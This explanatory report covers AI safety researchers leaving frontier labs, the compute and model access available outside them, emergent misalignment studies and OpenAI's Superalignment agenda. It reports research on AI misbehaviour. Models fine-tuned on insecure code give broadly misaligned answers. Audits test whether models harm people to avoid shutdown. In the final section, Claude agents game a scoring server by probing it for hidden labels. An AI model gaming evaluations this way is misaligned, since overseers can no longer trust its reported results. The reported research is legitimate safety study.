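# How AI safety researchers' work changed after they left frontier AI labs

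## Who left, and what could change a researcher's agenda

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and all three employ AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Dozens of these researchers left between 2023 and 2025. Some moved to rival labs, while others joined nonprofits, universities or government institutes, or began to work alone. Most of these institutions have far less compute (the processing power used to train models and run experiments) than frontier labs. They also tend to offer narrower model access (what a researcher may do with a model, from sending it prompts to inspecting and retraining it).

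Several of the researchers who left went on to do a different kind of research. Some may have changed because they had lost the means to continue their earlier work, but other explanations fit many of the same facts.

### What safety researchers do

Most safety researchers at the labs do prosaic alignment. They assume developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's methods, so they study and train today's kinds of model. In a training experiment, they change how a model learns and measure the effect on its behaviour. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This method becomes less reliable when the answers are too hard for people to judge. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to solve this problem, such as having two models debate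 before a judge.

Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model produce a given answer. They need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and often a lot of compute. Evaluators test what a finished model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether it deceives the people supervising it. They can run many of these tests just by sending the model prompts.

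Other safety work needs little computing power. Theorists look for definitions and proofs. Some work on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and agency are, mostly without experiments on models. Others study today's neural networks mathematically, so a researcher can stop running experiments and still work on prosaic alignment. Policy researchers work on rules for companies and governments. Forecasters estimate when AI will gain particular abilities and what might follow. They can do this outside a lab, but a job at one gives them an early look at unreleased models.

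### The departures

People had left OpenAI over safety before. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic with nine other former OpenAI staff (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*). The later departures began quietly. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI in 2023 for the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on theory. Jade Leung, a specialist in the governance of frontier AI, moved from OpenAI to the British government's AI safety team, according to the trade association techUK (2024). In February 2024 the team's chair announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, was joining as Research Director (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The institute had already hired 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, so new jobs were opening outside the labs just as more people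 began to leave them.

Safety researchers left OpenAI at a faster pace after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. William Saunders left early in 2024 and Daniel Kokotajlo in April, according to Fortune (2024). By mid-May, The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* listed seven departures among staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Saunders, Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they left.

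Sutskever announced his own company, Safe Superintelligence, a month after leaving OpenAI (*Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company*, 2024). Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same mission (Lazzaro, 2024). John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over Leike's post, followed him there in August because he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on work, Dupré reported. Collin Burns also went from OpenAI to Anthropic. In 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*).

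Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, and the company closed the AGI Readiness team he had led, according to The Next Web. Richard Ngo left OpenAI the following month for independent research. Steven Adler announced his departure in January 2025 in a post where he called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). David Duvenaud left Anthropic and returned to the University of Toronto.

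The only overall figure for OpenAI's losses comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left. This is an estimate by a former employee who had been gone for four months, and it depends heavily on who counts as working on AGI safety. OpenAI did not offer its own number. Goldman names eight leavers who are not among The Decoder's seven, which makes fifteen, close to the fourteen or so that Kokotajlo's figures imply. He may have had a slightly different set of people in mind, but his estimate seems about right. The figure covers staff rather than research, and Kokotajlo added that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects.

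### What counts as a change of agenda

In this report, a research agenda consists of the question a researcher pursues, the method she uses and the audience she intends to reach. An agenda change is a lasting change in any of these, so a single stray paper does not count. Recording the three separately is useful because one can change without the others.

A hypothetical researcher at a lab wants to know how to find out whether a model behaves well only while someone is testing it. For two years she trains copies of the company's model to misbehave whenever they meet a certain phrase, then measures which kinds of safety training remove the habit. She then joins a nonprofit that has no computing cluster. There she treats the model as a mathematical function with a hidden trigger and tries to prove how many tests an examiner would need to find it. Her question is the same, so her papers still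 open the same way, and her audience is largely the same because she still writes for other alignment researchers. But her method has changed completely, and she spends far less on computing.

### Four explanations

The resource explanation is that she changed because she lost compute and model access. If so, we would expect her to have started the proofs only after she left, or after the lab cut her team's share of the cluster. She would probably go back to training models if the nonprofit won a large computing grant, or if somebody released a good enough open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain). We would also expect her old teammates who moved to another lab, where they still have a cluster, to have changed less than she did.

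According to the selection explanation, researchers who leave had already turned to other work, or begun to, before they left, and their departure is more a sign of the change than its cause. If so, her notebooks from her last year at the lab should be full of attempted proofs, and a computing grant should not change what she works on.

The belief explanation is that the invented researcher has come to think different problems matter more. Her work could then start to change before or after the move, and more compute would not reverse the change, though another change of mind might. Such a belief would probably affect her research question first, because it is about which questions are worth asking. She kept her question, which is some evidence against this explanation in her case.

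Last, agendas may simply follow what the new employer or funder wants. For example, a researcher might do theory because a nonprofit advertised for theorists, then do something else at her next job. The old employer can matter too. Kokotajlo described to Goldman a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Someone who leaves such an employer may reach a new audience only because she is no longer discouraged from publishing.

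| Explanation | When the change begins | If compute and access return | Colleagues who moved to another lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | After departure, or after a cut inside the lab | The old work resumes | Changed less |
| Selection | Before departure | No effect | Changed less, because they had chosen to carry on |
| Belief | Whenever the belief changes | No effect | Changed as much, if they share the belief |
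| Employer | With the new job | No effect, unless the employer's aims change too | Changed as far as the new lab's aims differ |

Even if the people who went to another lab kept their methods, the comparison in the last column would not show whether the resource or the selection explanation is right. Those people may have kept their methods because they still had the compute, or because people who still wanted to train models took jobs where they could.

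The timing of a change is better evidence of its cause, but it can also mislead. A researcher who plans to leave may start on work she can take with her while she still has a cluster, so the expected loss of resources can change her work before she leaves. The cleanest test is to see what researchers do when they regain resources, but there are few chances to run it. The explanations can also overlap. A change of belief may be why somebody had already turned to other work before leaving, in which case belief and selection both explain the change.

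The two dismissals, of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, are of some interest because neither researcher chose when to leave, but two cases are not much evidence.

The resource explanation can also be tested directly only on researchers who used a lot of compute at a lab, because only they can lose it by leaving. Of the people named so far, those who clearly did compute-heavy work are Schulman, Hilton, Irving and the Superalignment researchers who trained models, including Leike and Burns. Hilton worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaling laws (how performance changes with the size of a model and its training) and interpretability, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Irving's team at DeepMind trained dialogue models. Duvenaud is a partial case, as he led work on evaluating models at Anthropic. Kokotajlo, Brundage, Ngo and Leung worked on forecasting, policy, governance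 or conceptual questions. If Kokotajlo works on forecasting both before and after he leaves, that is no evidence about compute either way. Cases like his can still show that something other than compute changes an agenda or keeps it the same.

Even fewer of these researchers lost access to a frontier lab's compute. Leike, Schulman and Burns still had it after moving to Anthropic, so they belong with the colleagues in the last column of the table. That leaves Hilton and Irving as the clearest cases, plus a few researchers who kept running experiments outside the labs.

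### Limits of the record

The researchers covered here are mostly prominent people, known because journalists wrote about them or because they wrote about themselves. Someone who left quietly for a university and continued the same experiments would be unlikely to appear. The sample is therefore probably biased towards dramatic departures, and perhaps towards dramatic changes in research direction.

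The reasons researchers give for leaving are a weak guide to why they left, because explanations given afterwards tend to be simpler than the decision was. Kokotajlo suspected that others had left because, like him, they thought OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he told Goldman that he could not speak for all of them.

Confidentiality agreements tend to make former staff's public statements overstate the importance of beliefs and understate that of resources. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in a passage that Willison quotes. Kokotajlo refused. He put the cost at 85 percent or more of his family's net worth, and the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still bound him, according to The Decoder.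 A researcher under such an agreement can safely say that she has become interested in theory, but not that the company gave her team too little compute.

In May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from these terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz quoted an exception for agreements that bound both sides. Few former employees had publicly confirmed their release when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared. In June, a group of current and former lab employees still complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing their concerns. Papers are therefore better evidence than farewell posts, because they are dated and show what a researcher did even if she wasn't free to talk about it.

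Eleven of that letter's 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to Time. The public record in general is also far thinner for DeepMind and Anthropic than for OpenAI, which does not necessarily mean that people there were more content. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months. Such a clause can delay a move to a rival lab, so a researcher who goes to a nonprofit may seem to have chosen a different kind of work when she had only chosen to leave.

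More people have since publicly left DeepMind and Anthropic. Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind in the summer of 2026 after raising concerns about its defence agreements, and two other former Google researchers set up a safety nonprofit, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction. His colleague Joe Benton had left its safety team shortly before to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives reasons that concern competition between the companies, not compute. These departures are too recent to show whether anyone's agenda has changed for good.

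## Compute and model access inside and outside the labs

Researchers who leave a frontier lab can still pay to send prompts to most of the strongest models, as the public can, but they can't decide how a lab trains its models.

### Levels of access

At the most basic level of access, a researcher pays to prompt a company's model through an interface and can't see how the model produces its answers. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The researcher uploads her examples, and the company trains a copy of its model on them. She can prompt the copy, but she doesn't get its weights. If she uses an open-weight model, she has the weights, so she can also read its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces an answer.

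Beyond this point she needs a lab's permission. Privileged access lets selected outsiders test a model before its release, or with some safeguards off. The British institute that Irving joined, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests closed models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

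Mostly only lab employees have full access to a frontier model's internals, and they can work with the newest model as freely as anyone can with an open-weight one. Even fewer people control a large training run, because that means choosing the data and rewards that shape a new frontier model. A job at a lab doesn't guarantee either one, and Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the fifth of its compute that it had promised.

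| Level of access | An experiment that needs it | An experiment that can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting through a paid interface | Measuring how often a company's released model deceives its users | Proving how many tests an examiner needs to find a hidden trigger |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Training a closed model on bad examples to see what else changes | Comparing how often released models refuse dangerous requests |
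| Open weights | Reading activations to see how a model represents a character it is playing | Training on bad examples and scoring only the answers |
| Privileged access | Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills without its safeguards | Testing the hacking skills of an open-weight model |
| Full access to a frontier model's internals | Searching the newest model's activations for signs that it recognises a test | Developing the search method on an open-weight model |
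| Control of a large training run | Checking whether a safety method still works in a frontier model's own training | Trying the method on a small model |

Researchers get deeper access to an open-weight model than a fine-tuning interface allows, but the open-weight model is usually weaker. Several experiments in the right-hand column are smaller versions of the ones beside them, so their value depends on whether results from small or older models carry over to the newest ones.

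### What the experiments cost

Prompting an AI model is cheap. In November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output for Claude Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Collecting 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $200 in output with Fable 5.2, or $50 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The experiment would cost more if the model reasoned at length before answering.

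Fine-tuning a mid-sized model can be cheaper than that. The American company Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open-weight models on the company's machines. In January 2026, Tinker charged $0.36 per million training tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, according to a copy of the price list on SkillsMP. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reported that the price for a smaller Qwen model would rise by 10% in July. If the mid-sized model's price rose by the same percentage, it is now about $0.40.

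The cost of a run is the number of training tokens times the number of passes through them times the price per token. If 6,000 examples are each 4,096 tokens long, a generous estimate for short pieces of code, they total 24.6 million tokens, and one pass costs just under $10. At 500 tokens per example, one pass costs $1.20.

A small reinforcement learning run is affordable too. If the model generates 512 answers of 2,000 tokens in each of 100 rounds and trains on all of them, the total is about 102 million tokens. Generating them costs about $31 at January's output price, and training on them costs about $41.

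Reinforcement learning at frontier scale is another matter. Labs do not publish what it costs, so any figure has to start from estimates of total training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶, and marks both figures as speculative. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Suppose that it manages 40 percent of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Then for GPT-5:

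6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 46 million chip-hours ≈ $92 million

If a tenth of this went to reinforcement learning, that part cost about $9 million, nearly a million times as much as the $10 fine-tuning run. Under the same assumptions, a tenth of Grok 4's training cost $70 million. Even if the rental price, the efficiency and the one-tenth share were each wrong by a factor of several, a gap would remain. Both models date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones probably cost more.

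Few safety researchers had a budget like that, even inside a lab. Much of their work involves making small changes to a model that has already been trained, and an outsider can now fund a lot of this work with an ordinary research grant.

### Emergent misalignment, a discovery from outside the labs

The discovery of emergent misalignment is the best-known example of what outsiders can do with modest access. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to behave badly in unrelated ways. Betley and Evans work at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley.

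They came across it by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The group was studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They had trained models such as GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, and the trained models described their own decisions as "bold". The group then trained models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples marked the code as insecure.

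When they asked the new model to rate the security of its code, it gave 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment at 40, which made them look further. They asked it harmless questions unrelated to code, and it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans or that a woman tired of her husband should feed him antifreeze. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

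The researchers could do all this through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, without access to GPT-4o's internals. They used open-weight models to check that the effect was not limited to one company's models. They did need a fairly large model, because GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. A team that could train only GPT-4o mini would probably have missed it.

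Other outsiders have since taken the work further, though they could examine the internals of only some models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training on four models and had another model score their alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 42, and the open-weight Qwen3.5's fell from 89 to 54. They could study only the answers of the GPT models, but they also asked Qwen3-235B to play 1,000 different characters and recorded its activations after each of its 94 layers. In the misaligned version, the activations for different characters varied along fewer dimensions, which fits their hypothesis that the training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart.

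The Qwen results are harder to interpret than the GPT ones. When Costa and Vicente trained Qwen3 on secure code as a control, the coherence of its answers fell from 99 to 46, so the training recipe itself caused some of the damage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how a model would score on particular questions afterwards, which is also impossible through an ordinary interface.

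Betley also helped test remedies. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt told it to format its answer like code, so a developer who ran only the standard test would have wrongly thought the problem was gone.

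In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues also examined inoculation prompting, a remedy Anthropic had used while training its own models with reinforcement learning. It involves telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, in the hope that the model will not start behaving badly in general. As outsiders, the researchers could not repeat Anthropic's training, so they imitated parts of it with ordinary fine-tuning and found that the remedy still left some hidden misalignment. Someone inside a lab would have to test whether this also happens in a frontier model's real training.

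OpenAI's own staff used their extra access to help explain emergent misalignment within four months of its discovery by outsiders. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. They also found a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a "toxic persona", and could make the misalignment stronger or weaker by adjusting that pattern.

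One famous success shows that a researcher who wants to keep training models can do important work without a lab's cluster, at least since 2025, though one case can't establish that outsiders usually do as well.

### How access changed from 2023 to 2026

Researchers who left a lab before the summer of 2023 and wanted to look inside a model had to use models much weaker than those at the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes Meta's Llama 2 70B, released that summer, as the first open model that approached the frontier. A lack of resources is therefore a more plausible reason for a researcher's turn to theory in 2023 than in 2026.

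Open-weight models have since stayed a few months behind the best closed ones. On an index of general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In October 2026 it put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and measured lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at launch has varied without a clear trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

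Other tests show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be nearer the truth. The averages also understate what a former lab employee loses. As Raschka points out, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and an employee might have worked with those.

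The lag of a few months matters little to someone studying the causes of emergent misalignment, because it appears in GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but it matters much more to someone studying whether the newest model can hide its intentions from a monitor.

The largest open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and a setup described by Mozilla uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Services like Tinker get around part of this problem by letting researchers fine-tune models too large for their own computers. Tinker added Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, when it opened to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE,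 2025).

Access to closed models has narrowed. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026. In July it shut out existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will end new fine-tuning jobs for everyone else. On 14 January it will switch off GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with all fine-tuned copies of them. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the original emergent misalignment experiment on GPT-4o, the model it used. Businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services in May 2026, according to Tessl, a software company.

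Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). A researcher in the middle of an experiment on the model would have suddenly lost access to it, although Anthropic has since released newer models to the public.

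Labs are also hiding more of their models' reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that this and tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies could widen the gap between Chinese and Western models to nine months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a wider gap would also affect outside researchers. Those who study how models reason would see less of the closed models' reasoning, and the open models they could use instead would be further behind.

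Some programmes ease these limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered outside researchers free API credit, which makes prompting cheaper but doesn't let them inspect a model's internals. Grants that include compute are more useful to people who want to train models. The largest recent scheme of this kind also raises the question of what funders want outsiders to do.

### Do grants steer outsiders towards theory?

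In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for independent alignment research. Its early backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Total funding had grown to £27 million by the time the project announced its first 60 grants, according to AISI. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, on 19 February 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million each, and some also get compute.

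In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute. It says the labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, where it wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. It adds that today's dominant methods might fail to scale, in which case the field would need people who had been working on something different. The research areas it lists for the fund include computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

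This is a reasonable division of labour, and it could also push people towards theory. A researcher who reads that list before applying has some reason to propose a proof instead of an experiment. If she had trained models at a lab, her change of method would look like a result of losing compute, although the direct cause was the funder's preference. The funder prefers theory partly because outsiders lack compute, so the two causes are hard to separate here.

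But the size of the grants does not force researchers into theoretical work. The smallest typical grant, £50,000, would pay for more than 6,000 fine-tuning runs at $10 each. On the estimate above, the largest would cover less than a tenth of the cost of training GPT-5, but so would most safety team budgets inside labs. OpenAI also says its contribution did not influence how the fund chooses projects and went to proposals that had already passed expert review. If so, OpenAI's stated interests cannot have shaped the proposals in that round, though they may well affect what people propose next time.

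The fund also opened too late to have influenced most of these choices. Hilton joined a theory nonprofit in 2023, two years before the Alignment Project existed, and most of the other researchers who left OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 had chosen their next work before it opened. An earlier funder could have influenced some of them, but that would need evidence from the individual cases.

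## OpenAI's Superalignment team: one project, different destinations

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the closest of the individual cases to a controlled comparison. Until 2024 its members shared an agenda, an employer and a supply of compute. Some then moved to another frontier lab, while others gave up lab research. If the resource explanation is right, the work of those who gave up lab research should have changed more, and in ways that a shortage of compute can explain.

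### The plan

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of supervising models whose answers people can't judge. OpenAI believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline, ending in July 2027, for solving the core technical problems.

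The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, run it on vast amounts of compute, and have it work on aligning a superintelligence. People would first have to be able to trust this automated researcher, so the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people can't check. It could either have other AI systems help with the checking or learn how a model generalises from tasks that people can check. It would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

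Nearly all of this work involves training models or looking inside them, so members of the team stood to lose a lot of compute and model access if they left.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a way to study the supervision of superhuman models before any existed. They let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and a stronger model stand in for the superhuman one. For each task they trained three models:

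1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor, and they had it label a fresh set of questions, on which it made mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this score the ceiling.

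Their main measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student gets 75 percent. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the bad labels.

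The team tried this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Training rewards the student for copying the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious why the student should beat its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggested that a strong model already has the ability to do the task from its original training, so the labels only have to bring it out. Some of their measurements fit this idea, since larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels, so it was gradually learning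 the mistakes too.

One remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

The other tasks went less well. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it improved when the team trained a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labelled its data. On ChatGPT preferences, the students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. The preference result matters more than the chess result because companies train chatbots on predictions of this kind. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

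They also listed reasons why the real problem could be harder. Large models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, so a future model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's original training data also included examples of people doing similar tasks. People can't provide such examples of superhuman work, so whatever a model knows beyond human level may be harder to bring out.

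Some of the project's research could be done outside a frontier lab. Burns and colleagues saw it as an advantage that anyone could study the problem with any pair of models, without expensive state-of-the-art ones, and they released code. However, their own experiments depended on OpenAI because they used GPT-4 before its chatbot training, a series of smaller models built the same way, and private ChatGPT data. A member who left could therefore have continued the research on weaker models but could not have repeated all of the original experiments.

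By the end of August 2024, at least seven of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI.

### The missing compute

When it announced the team, OpenAI also promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on aligning superintelligence. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to this. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

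Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, one source said. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so the promise may not have been to this team alone.

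daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share of compute at 1 to 2 percent. On the least generous reading of its promise, OpenAI might not yet have broken it by May 2024. But OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four years, so the team never received the fourth year's compute.

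Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But after resigning, Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. They said the problem grew worse after the attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute, had voted for the removal and never returned to work. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

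Researchers can therefore lose compute without leaving a lab. If the resource explanation is right, a cut inside a lab should also change research agendas. The Superalignment team had such a cut, or at least a shortage, but it seems to have limited the size of the team's projects more than their kind. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the more ambitious ideas. There is no sign that members responded by turning to theory, and Leike responded by changing employers.

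OpenAI dissolved the team after he resigned and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then set out an approach to safety based on rigorous testing and tight feedback. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing models in development and less on how to make much more capable future models safe. So even members who stayed at OpenAI could not be sure of continuing the same research.

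### The researchers who went to Anthropic

Leike started at Anthropic less than two weeks after he resigned. In a post that Lazzaro quoted, he wrote that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. All three had been part of the plan at OpenAI.

He still had the same goal in January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that his field only had to build a model that was as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they could trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He thought this was close. Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code, whereas a year earlier they had written most of their code by hand.

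Leike's work had also widened. Much of the post is about how Anthropic's commercial models behave, which his colleagues measure by automated auditing. One model places the tested model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and another model evaluates what it does. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was better aligned than the models of the previous spring. The 2023 plan already included automated searches for bad behaviour. But a company with a product to release has its own reasons to want this work done, so the employer explanation fits the shift in emphasis well.

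The hardest part of the old agenda remained unsolved, even with a lab's resources. Leike reported that his colleagues had focused their scalable oversight research for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose answers cannot be scored reliably, but had made little progress.

The clearest continuation of the old project is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. They used the Superalignment team's test problem to try out the team's larger plan. The paper's five authors included Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who like Leike had co-written the 2023 paper and left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Joe Benton, who has since gone to METR.

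The weak supervisor was an open-weight Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was an open-weight Qwen model with four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they could read one another's findings on a shared forum. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, their best PGR was 0.97.

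That number probably overstates how good the method is. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways none of the authors had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked and ignored the weak supervisor.

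Results on new data are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student model worse at coding.

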